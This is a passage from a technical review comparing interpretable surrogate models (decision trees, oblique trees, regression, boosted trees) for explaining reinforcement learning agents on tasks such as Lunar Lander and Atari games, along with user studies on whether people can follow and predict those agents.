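| BET | Number of Bones and levels, and the value of $\sigma$ |
| All methods | Size of the log, number of training runs, and error bars |

These choices can greatly change the results. In the 2022 experiments, Liu, Liu and colleagues used trees of depth five or ten, and warned that their tree baselines could do badly with poorly chosen settings. A binary tree has at most 32 leaves at depth five and 1,024 at depth ten. If the 2024 trees had a depth of only five, their failure on Lunar Lander would be much less surprising.

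The missing sizes also make it impossible to judge how readable the successful models were. With four actions and five Bones per action, a full BET with three levels of nodes would have 21 nodes and 420 Bones, or 3,360 numbers on Lunar Lander. A single level would have only 20 Bones. A reader could study 20 typical states, but 420 would be much harder. Boosting's score of 223 might likewise have come from 20 trees or 2,000.

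The 2024 paper does not describe Predator-Prey. In the 2022 version, the predator chases a randomly moving prey on a 20×20 grid and loses one point for each step until it catches the prey. The two start about 13 moves apart on average, so a well-trained predator should usually need far fewer than 70 steps. An average return of about −70 therefore suggests the 2024 version had different rules.

VIPER's results are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't say how VIPER weighted its training states. VIPER normally uses Q-values and action probabilities for this, but the setting that Liu and colleagues chose rules them out. They either gave VIPER the Q-values anyway, so that it had information the other methods lacked, or replaced its weights with something else, in which case the scores belong to a modified method.

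Fidelity should be the main measure here, since the goal is to explain the teacher. Liu and colleagues ran 100 tests of 1,000 decisions each and report that BET had the highest fidelity on every task, but they show these results only in a chart, without exact numbers. They also don't say whether the decisions came from states the teacher reached or states each surrogate reached. So readers can't tell from the text or the table whether CART, when it crashed the lander, was agreeing with the teacher 70% of the time or 98%.

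### Later tests

No later study appears to have compared all four models on the same teachers. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (Cardenas-Cartagena, Falzari and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It includes nearest neighbours and boosted trees (XGBoost) but no single decision tree.

These models had no teacher to copy. In upside-down reinforcement learning, an agent plays, records what happened and learns to predict which action leads to a given result:

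$$a = f(s, d_r, d_t)$$

where $d_r$ is the reward it should collect and $d_t$ the number of steps it has to do so. A person can then ask the trained model for, say, 60 points in the next 100 steps. Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues trained each model five times, for 500 episodes each time, and used the software's default settings for everything except the neural network. These are some of their average returns, with the spread for each:

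| Model | Cart-pole | Acrobot | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 199.9 ± 0.3 | −75.0 ± 15.4 | −157.0 ± 71.3 |
| Random forest | 188.3 ± 13.8 | −100.1 ± 62.8 | −54.7 ± 96.2 |
| XGBoost | 199.3 ± 4.1 | −100.0 ± 34.7 | −77.0 ± 89.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.1 ± 50.3 | −160.5 ± 36.7 | −128.5 ± 47.5 |

(In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-part arm up to a target height and loses a point for each step it takes.)

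Boosting beat nearest neighbours on all three tasks, as it did on Lunar Lander in the BET experiment. The difference was clearest on cart-pole, where 200 is the maximum. On Lunar Lander, every model had a negative average, so the results are weak evidence of how well each could represent the policy of an agent that lands safely. Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues also set different targets for the models on that task, 136 points in 389 steps for XGBoost but only 62 points in 112 steps for the nearest-neighbour model, because they based each target on the model's recent training.

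## Do other experiments find the same?

Other experiments give partly the same results. Other researchers also find that the best kind of surrogate depends on the task, but some of their decision trees land the lunar lander safely, while the trees in Liu and colleagues' comparison lost hundreds of points. Nearly all of this evidence concerns trees, linear models and small networks, because few researchers have tested nearest neighbours or boosting on the same teachers.

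### Forty thousand small policies

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment, reported in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They fitted about 40,000 surrogates to trained networks from a public collection. The surrogates were linear models, CART trees, oblique trees (whose tests combine several features) and small neural networks. The trees came in five sizes, from 4 to 128 nodes.

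Kohler and colleagues used eight classic control problems (including Lunar Lander), four simulated robots and four Atari games. They replaced the Atari screen images with numbers describing the objects shown, from 20 numbers in Pong to 452 in Breakout. They measured return over 100 episodes and did not report fidelity.

DAgger beat behaviour cloning on classic control and robot tasks. This result averages over all four kinds of surrogate, so the benefit is not limited to trees. The experiments did not include cloning on Atari, where VIPER's weighting of critical states did best. The surrogates almost always matched their teachers on classic control, but on average they did worse than their teachers on the robot tasks and Atari games.

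Small networks tended to earn the most reward on classic control tasks, and trees tended to earn the most on Atari games. The Atari result is less certain because only about 400 of the surrogates played Atari games. No surrogate solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 features and 18 actions. A tree with far more than 128 nodes might have done better, but it would have been much harder to read.

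### Measuring readability without readers

Studies with human readers are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues used two substitutes based on Lipton's idea of simulatability. They measured the time a computer needs to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of tracing one decision, and the size of the program in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

Both measurements can mislead if a software library hides the work. At first, surrogates of the same kind had nearly the same scores however many parameters they contained. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrote every policy as plain Python, with each operation written out in order, and called this "unfolding". One of their linear policies for mountain car gives each action a score, where $x$ is the car's position and $v$ its velocity:

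$$
\begin{aligned}
y_{\text{left}} &= 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575\\
y_{\text{none}} &= -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63\\
y_{\text{right}} &= -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054
\end{aligned}
$$

The car takes the action with the highest score. At $x = -0.5$ and $v = 0.02$, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. If the velocity is −0.02 instead, they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. A reader can check with six multiplications that the car pushes in its direction of travel in both cases.

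The two measures rank trees and networks differently because a tree uses only a few of its tests for each decision, while a network uses all of its weights. For Lunar Lander, a network with two hidden layers of four units fits into about a dozen lines, but each decision takes 64 multiplications. In the experiment, trees were faster than networks, but networks could be smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters.

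Running time and byte count are only rough guides to human effort. A processor multiplies two numbers almost as fast as it compares them, but a person takes much longer to multiply, so running time probably understates the advantage of trees. Standard Python formatting adds four spaces for each level of nesting, which inflates the byte count of deep trees. Neither measure reflects whether the features mean anything to the reader.

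Kohler and colleagues support their measures by showing that these lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. They also found that larger and slower networks took longer to verify mathematically. But they verified only networks, so the verification times can't show whether the measures compare networks with trees correctly.

### Trees against two kinds of regression

Qian and colleagues compared full, unpruned CART trees with two kinds of regression. They trained all the surrogates by behaviour cloning on 1,000 episodes per teacher. The surrogates took as input 16 numbers from a neural encoder in the Atari games MsPacman and RoadRunner, and the usual eight physical features in Lunar Lander. The teachers were agents trained with three standard algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C.

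Logistic regression gives each action its own score, like the mountain car policy above. Linear regression predicts the action's code number and rounds it. These are the surrogates' returns as percentages of the teacher's return:

| Task and teacher | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
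| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

(The table omits the A2C teachers for the two Atari games, which took a single action throughout.)

Linear regression fails because the numbers that stand for the actions have no meaningful order. On Lunar Lander, 0 means do nothing, 1 means fire the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If the teacher does nothing in half of a group of similar states and fires the main engine in the other half, the average is 1, so the surrogate fires the left engine.

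The percentages for the DQN lander may be misleading, because the teacher probably scored far less than 200 points and dividing by a small score makes every percentage look extreme. If the teacher had earned 200, the linear surrogate would have averaged −2,942, more than eight times as bad as the worst model in Liu and colleagues' table.

Qian and colleagues also report fidelity for this teacher. The tree agreed with the teacher in 78.0% of states and logistic regression in 73.0%, but logistic regression's return was more than four times the tree's. They conclude that return should be the main measure, which suits a model meant to replace the teacher better than one meant to explain it.

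The PPO tree kept 81.8% of its teacher's return after plain cloning, so cloning alone is unlikely to explain why Liu and colleagues' CART tree averaged −310. However, Qian and colleagues' trees had no size limit, and their published diagrams show only the top three levels. The full trees, which earned these returns, are harder to read.

### Pruning a tree by letting it play

Ringer and Tokic tested how far a tree can be cut back before it plays badly. They fitted CART trees with up to 1,024 leaves to large logs of teachers' state-action pairs on ten tasks, using each task's numerical features. They measured only return. On six tasks, the full tree's return was within about 10% of its teacher's, but on the two-legged Walker robot its return was 1,815, compared with the teacher's 3,917.

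CART's usual pruning can remove a rarely used branch that prevents a crash. Ringer and Tokic's method also starts with rarely used branches, but it checks the effect of each cut:

1. Run the tree and count how often it reaches each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its return.
4. Keep the change if the return is high enough. Otherwise, split the batch in half and try each half separately.

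The minimum return at step $i$ is

$$R_{\min,i} = \min\big(\max(R_{i-1} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ R_{\text{base}} - \Delta\big)$$

where $R_{i-1}$ is the return before the cut, $R_{\text{base}}$ is the original tree's return, $\Delta$ is the largest loss allowed in one step and $\Phi$ is an absolute floor. The last term prevents one lucky run from setting an impossibly high standard for the next cut.

This method did better on most tasks than limiting the tree's depth or merging branches in which one action already dominated. On the version of Lunar Lander with continuous throttles, where the teacher averaged 262, it produced these trees among others:

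| Leaves | Average return | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | ± 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | ± 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | ± 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | ± 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | ± 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves scored higher than the one with 116 and passed the 200-point threshold. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning sometimes helps by removing branches that overfit. Luck probably plays a part too, because the trees with 31 and 33 leaves averaged only 168 and 194. The best of many noisy scores is likely to fall when that tree is tested again.

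A tree small enough to print on one page kept roughly three-quarters of its teacher's return. We don't know whether it still resembled the teacher, because the pruning rule uses only return.

### Oblique trees and better samples

An oblique tree can be smaller still, because each test compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold:

$$w_1 s^{(1)} + w_2 s^{(2)} + \dots + w_n s^{(n)} \le \tau$$

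Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, tested oblique and CART trees of depths 1 to 10 on seven control tasks, using each task's standard features and measuring return. They had found earlier that trees fitted to a teacher's own episodes often failed. They attribute this to distribution shift and to repetitive data. An agent that balances a pole, for example, spends most of its time near the upright position, so the log contains thousands of nearly identical states.

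One remedy was to draw random states from a box around the region the teacher visited and record the teacher's action in each. But states drawn this way can be impossible. A pendulum's features, for example, include both the sine and the cosine of its angle, which can't vary independently.

Their iterative method avoids this problem. It starts with 20,000 states from the teacher's episodes and fits a set of trees. It then takes 1,000 states visited by the tree with the highest return so far, labels them with the teacher's actions, adds them to the data and repeats. This is close to DAgger, except that the best tree so far always collects the new states.

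The iterative method performed best overall, and an oblique tree of depth two solved Lunar Lander. Such a tree has at most three tests and four leaves. Its tests contain at most 27 numbers, with eight weights and a threshold in each, so a person can easily calculate the tree's action even though the weighted sums have no plain meaning.

Engelhardt and colleagues fitted ten oblique trees each time and kept the one with the highest return, so their result shows that a tiny tree can do the task but doesn't show that a single fit will usually find one.

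### Rules for continuous actions

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) extends oblique trees to agents with continuous actions, such as setting an engine throttle. A CART leaf gives one fixed throttle setting, so the tree needs many small steps to approximate a smooth change. An ORCAID leaf contains a linear formula, so the throttle can vary with the state. ORCAID then merges neighbouring leaves when one formula fits both, and turns the result into rules.

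Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared it with CART and two rule-based methods on nine tasks with their standard features. Cubist uses linear formulas too, but each of its conditions tests a single feature. RuleFit adds rules to one overall linear model. All four methods used DAgger, and each result averages nine runs. The table gives the percentage of the teacher's return, with model size in brackets. Size is roughly a count of the conditions and coefficients:

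| Task | ORCAID | CART | Cubist | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 90 (316) | 39 (4,099) | 88 (1,161) | 79 (137) |
| Swimmer | 90 (62) | 95 (2,384) | 101 (2,761) | 87 (109) |
| Hopper | 89 (720) | 17 (4,238) | 86 (850) | 85 (287) |
| HalfCheetah | 78 (3,215) | 47 (6,032) | 85 (7,500) | 46 (721) |

Cubist, which uses linear formulas but no oblique tests, got about as much reward as ORCAID on Lunar Lander and Hopper. The linear formulas therefore probably account for most of ORCAID's improvement over CART. Oblique tests and merging seem mainly to make the model smaller.

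Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measured fidelity as the average squared difference between the surrogate's action and the teacher's. On Hopper, CART copied the teacher more closely than RuleFit, with an error of 0.056 against 0.077, but it earned 17% of the teacher's return while RuleFit earned 85%.

CART's poor result on Lunar Lander may be partly due to the training data. For that task, every method started with 5,000 states scattered around 30 typical ones, a sampling scheme designed for ORCAID. CART's squared error was almost twice as high on new states as on its training states, which suggests that it overfitted. Its tree had a size of 4,099, which is about 200 leaves by the paper's formula. Ringer and Tokic's tree did much better on the same task with 32 leaves, though it had a different teacher.

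ORCAID's rules also helped expose flaws in the teachers. Many of the tasks are symmetric, so a good response on one side should also work on the other. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues took a rule from the surrogate, reversed the sign of one or more features in its conditions, and made the teacher follow the new rule wherever it applied. On Lunar Lander this raised the teacher's return by up to 8.2%, compared with 4.9% for rules taken from CART trees. Such an improvement is evidence about the teacher itself, because the teacher makes every other decision during the test.

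### Lunar Lander across the studies

The results for Lunar Lander are easiest to compare when the size of each tree and its training data are next to its return:

| Study | Tree | Training data | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | CART, size not given | Fixed log | −310 (teacher 283) |
| Qian and colleagues | CART, no size limit | Teacher's episodes | 46% to 82% of teacher's |
| Ringer and Tokic | CART, up to 1,024 leaves | Teacher's state-action pairs | 233 (teacher 149) |
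| Ringer and Tokic, continuous throttles | CART, pruned to 32 leaves | Same, with pruning checked by return | 206 (teacher 262) |
| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, continuous throttles | CART, about 200 leaves | DAgger with resampled states | 39% of teacher's |
| Engelhardt and colleagues | Oblique, depth 2 | Iterative sampling | At least 200 |

The trees with a known return of 200 or more either had up to 1,024 leaves or came from a procedure that selected trees by their return. Liu and colleagues don't report allowing CART that many leaves or selecting its trees by return. No study varied tree size, sampling and selection separately on one teacher, so we can't tell which mattered most.

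### What the input features contribute

On Atari, a tree's success depends heavily on how the screen images are preprocessed. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) grouped neighbouring pixels of the same colour into objects and recorded each object's position and velocity. They then fitted trees to DQN-type agents on 13 games, using a software library's default settings. The training data came from 25 episodes per game, each starting with a different number of idle steps. They measured fidelity but not return.

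On five new episodes per game, the trees matched their teachers in at least 95% of states on ten of the 13 games. They did worst on Boxing (58.0%), where a moving fist keeps changing the shape of the objects.

The high scores may partly be due to repetition between episodes. These games play out the same way whenever the actions are the same, so a new episode can closely resemble an old one. When Sieusahai and Guzdial made the game repeat the previous action 25% of the time, fidelity on new episodes fell from 99.0% to 72.6% on Seaquest and from 99.5% to 65.3% on Space Invaders.

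They also tested whether the teachers relied on the same objects as the surrogates. They used a boosted model of 100 trees to find changes to the most important objects that would alter the surrogate's prediction, then gave the altered states to the teacher. The teacher changed its action in 72% of cases on average. This is some evidence that both models relied on the same objects, but they did not report how often equally large changes to random objects would also have changed the teacher's action.

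Results on Seaquest can vary widely with the design of the study. Sieusahai and Guzdial's trees matched their teacher in 99.0% of states, while VIPER trees in the ProtoX study matched theirs in only 31%, and none of Kohler and colleagues' small surrogates could solve the game. The three studies used different teachers and features, and only Kohler and colleagues' result measures how well a surrogate plays.

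A tree with good results can also use inputs that people can't interpret. In Qian and colleagues' MsPacman tree for the PPO teacher, one path requires feature 13 to be above 0.81, feature 7 to be at most 1.97 and feature 11 to be at most 20.08. At the leaf it leads to, the teacher chose the same action in 99.7% of 76,141 training states. The path is short and accurate, but nobody knows what the three features represent. The first test in their Lunar Lander tree is easy to understand, since it checks whether vertical velocity is at most −0.05.

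Two studies can reach different conclusions about which features matter, even when the features are clear. Qian and colleagues found that vertical velocity had the most influence on all three of their lander teachers. Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues, who trained tree ensembles directly by upside-down reinforcement learning, found that their random forest relied most on height and hardly at all on leg contact, even near the ground. That forest averaged −55 points on Lunar Lander, so its reliance on height may help explain why it landed badly.

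## Can people use these models to understand an agent?

Researchers often assume that people can read a small tree, but seldom check. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, point out that only 16 of the 74 papers in an earlier survey of explainable reinforcement learning included a user study. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (2024), which deals with agents that observe only part of their situation, relies on earlier work to treat small trees as a proxy for explainability. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, warn that very deep trees are hard to understand but consider sufficiently sparse ones interpretable. They illustrate this by displaying the policy alongside physical robots in a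 14-car driving scenario, which doesn't show whether an onlooker understands the policy.

Studies with people can measure whether they can follow a surrogate, predict the agent, or trust it. Following a surrogate means working out which action it would choose in a given state. Predicting the agent means saying what the agent itself would do, and trusting it means being willing to rely on its decisions. A person might follow the tree for a lander correctly in a state where the network would fire a different engine, and so predict the agent wrongly. Another might trust the lander after watching one smooth landing, without being able to predict its actions.

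### Following a tree

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested whether 15 people could follow three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a decision list (a chain of if-then rules) and a simplified neural network. Participants were timed as they worked out what each policy would do in five states, and then rated how interpretable and usable it was.

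Qian and colleagues ran a larger study of this kind in their paper on ReShap. They gave 50 participants a decision tree for the game MsPacman and asked which action the tree would choose in each of four states. They measured response time, accuracy (the share of answers that matched the tree's output) and trust on a scale from 1 to 5. They present the results in charts and give no accuracy rate, average time or average trust rating in the text. They also tested no second model, so even perfect accuracy would not show that a tree is easier to follow than, say, logistic regression.

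Participants can answer the questions by comparing numbers. In question 2, feature 2 is 6,187.522, feature 4 is 765.015 and feature 12 is 6,892.513. These values fit the tree in an earlier version of the work, Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, but not the tree printed in the paper, which has thresholds such as 0.81 and 20.08. The earlier tree tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, then whether feature 4 is at most 2,304.729, and then whether feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. All three are true, so the answer is action 7. A participant can get this right without knowing what any of the features represents.

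The 2025 version reports the same task with 30 participants, all trained in reinforcement learning, some of whom may also be among the 50 in the 2026 paper. The 2025 method fitted the tree to only 36 states, one near the boundary between each pair of the game's nine actions, whereas the 2026 method uses every state the teacher visited. The questions suggest that the 50 participants used the older tree. If so, we can learn little from their answers about the newer trees, whose fidelity and return the 2026 paper reports.

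### Predicting what the agent will do

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) asked 231 people, recruited online, to predict how an agent would drive a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then watched four eight-second clips and chose what the car would do next from five options. Afterwards they answered the same questions with one of four explanations: a decision tree of depth three, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of the text, or a program made of if-else statements. All four contained the same rules.

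People with the tree got about 1.1 more questions right, out of four, than people with the basic text, and about 1.3 more than people with the simplified text. The researchers also calculated a score that takes confidence into account:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{a,i}\,\delta_{a,i} - \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{b,i}\,\delta_{b,i}$$

$\delta$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, $c$ is the participant's confidence from 0.2 to 1, and $a$ and $b$ stand for after and before the explanation. Someone who first gets two questions right and two wrong, all with a confidence of 0.6, starts at 0. If they then get all four right with a confidence of 0.8, their score is 3.2. On this scale, the tree beat the simplified text by 2.5 points, and the program beat the simplified text by 1.4.

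The tree and the program contain the same logic, but participants found the program significantly harder to use. Kohler and colleagues use running time as one stand-in for human effort, but it would not show this effect of layout. Background also matters, because people with little experience of computer science did relatively better with the simplified text than the overall results suggest. Only 46 participants reported any such experience.

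*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), an earlier account of the same experiment, includes some of the participants' comments. One said the tree helped them focus on the other car that mattered most to the decision, and the nearest car was indeed the most important factor in the policy. Another disliked the tree and wanted animated instructions on the video instead.

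This is good evidence that people can apply a small, accurate tree to scenes they are watching. But the tree was the car's actual policy, which Tambwekar and Gombolay took from a collection of driving policies specified by people, so its fidelity was 100% by construction. If a tree were fitted to a neural network, its errors in predicting the network would add to the reader's errors in applying the tree.

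### Reading a tree while doing something else

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations in the game Minecraft. A person builds a house while a software robot gathers materials and crafts some of the parts. Two trees control the robot, one to infer what the person is doing and one to choose the robot's action. At any moment, each tree is two levels deep and has four leaves.

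In the first experiment, 48 people watched three episodes of about ten minutes each. One episode had no explanation, one had a short phrase giving the trees' current outputs, and one showed the full trees with the active path highlighted. The researchers interrupted each episode every two minutes to ask questions. Explanations made no significant difference to what people knew about the current situation, which they could already see on the screen. The explanations did help people answer harder questions about how the robot made decisions and what it would do next, including if its inputs changed.

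In the second experiment, people played alongside the robot. Novices worked better with explanations, although the more detailed ones could overload them. Experts did worse with explanations than without, and Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues conclude that the effort of paying attention to the explanation outweighed the benefit for them. The same tree could therefore help an engineer who has time to study it but hinder an operator who has to act while reading it.

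### How large can a tree be?

None of these studies varied the size of a tree to find when people can no longer follow it. The highway tree had at most eight leaves and the Minecraft trees had four each. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* asked people to write driving policies as trees and limited the depth to four to reduce mental effort.

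Trees that can land a spacecraft are often larger than this. Ringer and Tokic's pruned tree that passed 200 points had 32 leaves, and Bewley and Lawry used a tree with 450 leaves to describe their agent. Engelhardt and colleagues' oblique tree needed at most four leaves, but none of the trees in the highway and Minecraft studies had oblique tests. So we don't know from these experiments whether people could use any of the successful lander trees to predict what an agent will do.

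### Recognising an agent's goal

People who want to find faults in an agent may need to know what it is trying to achieve as well as what it will do next. In October 2025, Towers and colleagues tested how well 100 participants could identify an agent's goal from different types of explanation. They trained separate MsPacman agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. Each participant answered 16 questions, four for each type of explanation. In each question, they saw a game state with an explanation and had to pick the agent's goal from the four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

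| What the explanation showed | Correct answers | Average self-rated understanding, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| The agent's next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Parts of the screen that most influence the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life. It was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus sign.

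In the comparison, people who were told the agent's next action did only slightly better than chance. The comparison didn't include decision trees, nearest neighbours or boosted trees, but this result is relevant to all three because a surrogate fitted to a behaviour log predicts one action at a time. Showing people a whole decision tree might work better, since they can also check what it predicts in other states.

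Like a nearest-neighbour model, the best explanation finds a similar past case. But it also plays a video of what happened next, whereas an ordinary nearest-neighbour surrogate returns separate states and actions. The 53% may therefore depend on the video.

None of these studies tested nearest-neighbour or boosted-tree surrogates with people. The closest evidence for explanation by example is Vamshi and Yang's experiment, in which people who had seen prototypes were better at predicting when a racing car would fail. None of the studies provides comparable evidence for boosted trees.

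### Confidence and trust

People's ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation works. In the table, participants felt they understood the next-action explanations almost as well as the videos, but they were right only about half as often. Their very confident answers based on the next action were right 20.8% of the time, which is below chance. Confidence was more informative with the videos, where very confident answers were right 60.3% of the time and unconfident ones 31.2%.

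The highway study found a similar mismatch. Participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, although the tree helped them make better predictions. The type of explanation had no significant effect on trust. The experiment also tested first impressions. Some participants first watched a video of the car reaching the finish line, and others watched it crash, although the same policy controlled the car in both videos. People who saw the car succeed had a more positive attitude towards it but were no better at predicting its actions.

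In the ReShap study, participants rated their trust after the four questions, from not relying on the tree's decisions at all to relying on them fully. Tracing a path doesn't show whether the tree plays well or resembles the teacher, so a high rating would not be evidence of either. Qian and colleagues also describe a task in which people rate paired clips of the teacher and the surrogate, but the trust rating they list as a measure concerns only the tree.

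### When a readable surrogate misleads

A person who follows a surrogate perfectly can predict the agent only as well as the surrogate does. Suppose a reader works out the surrogate's action correctly in a share $c$ of states, and the surrogate has fidelity $f$. If the reader's mistakes are equally common whether or not the surrogate is right, the reader predicts the agent correctly in a share

$$p = cf + (1-c)\,q$$

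of states, where $q$ is how often a mistaken reading happens to match the agent's real action.

In the 2025 version of the ReShap work, one tree for the game RoadRunner had a fidelity of 54.7%. A reader would predict the teacher's action 54.7% of the time with $c = 1$, and between 49% and 59% of the time with $c = 0.9$. If the teacher took its most common action in 60% of states, someone who had never seen the tree could do better by always naming that action. Yet the tree earned slightly more reward than its teacher, so someone watching it play would have no reason to doubt it.

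A clear rule can also discourage people from looking further. Suppose a lander tree's rule is to fire the main engine whenever the lander is falling fast, but the network it explains fires a side engine first if the lander is tilted. An engineer reading the tree would conclude that tilt doesn't matter to the agent in a fast descent, and might leave tilted descents out of the safety tests. An engineer without the tree would have less reason to leave them out.

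This problem can arise even when an agent learns a tree directly. The 15-person study used differentiable trees. During training, the tests in these trees give weights between yes and no, so the tree can learn like a neural network. The researchers then converted them into ordinary trees for people to read. Paleja, Niu and colleagues point out that the usual conversion produces a tree inconsistent with the trained one, and that it may perform worse.

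The wording of a question can also make it unclear whether people understand the agent or only the explanation. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* asked people to observe two agents in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. The instructions told them to judge whether each explanation was reasonable and helpful, and to give the agent's next move "according to the explanation". A person could follow the second instruction correctly even if the explanation was wrong about the agent.

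Researchers could test whether a surrogate misleads people by including states where it disagrees with the teacher and marking the answers against the teacher's actions. If people who have read the surrogate do worse in those states than people who have not, it has misled them. The ReShap study marked answers against the tree, and in the highway and Minecraft studies the trees were the agents' real policies, so none of the three could have detected this effect.
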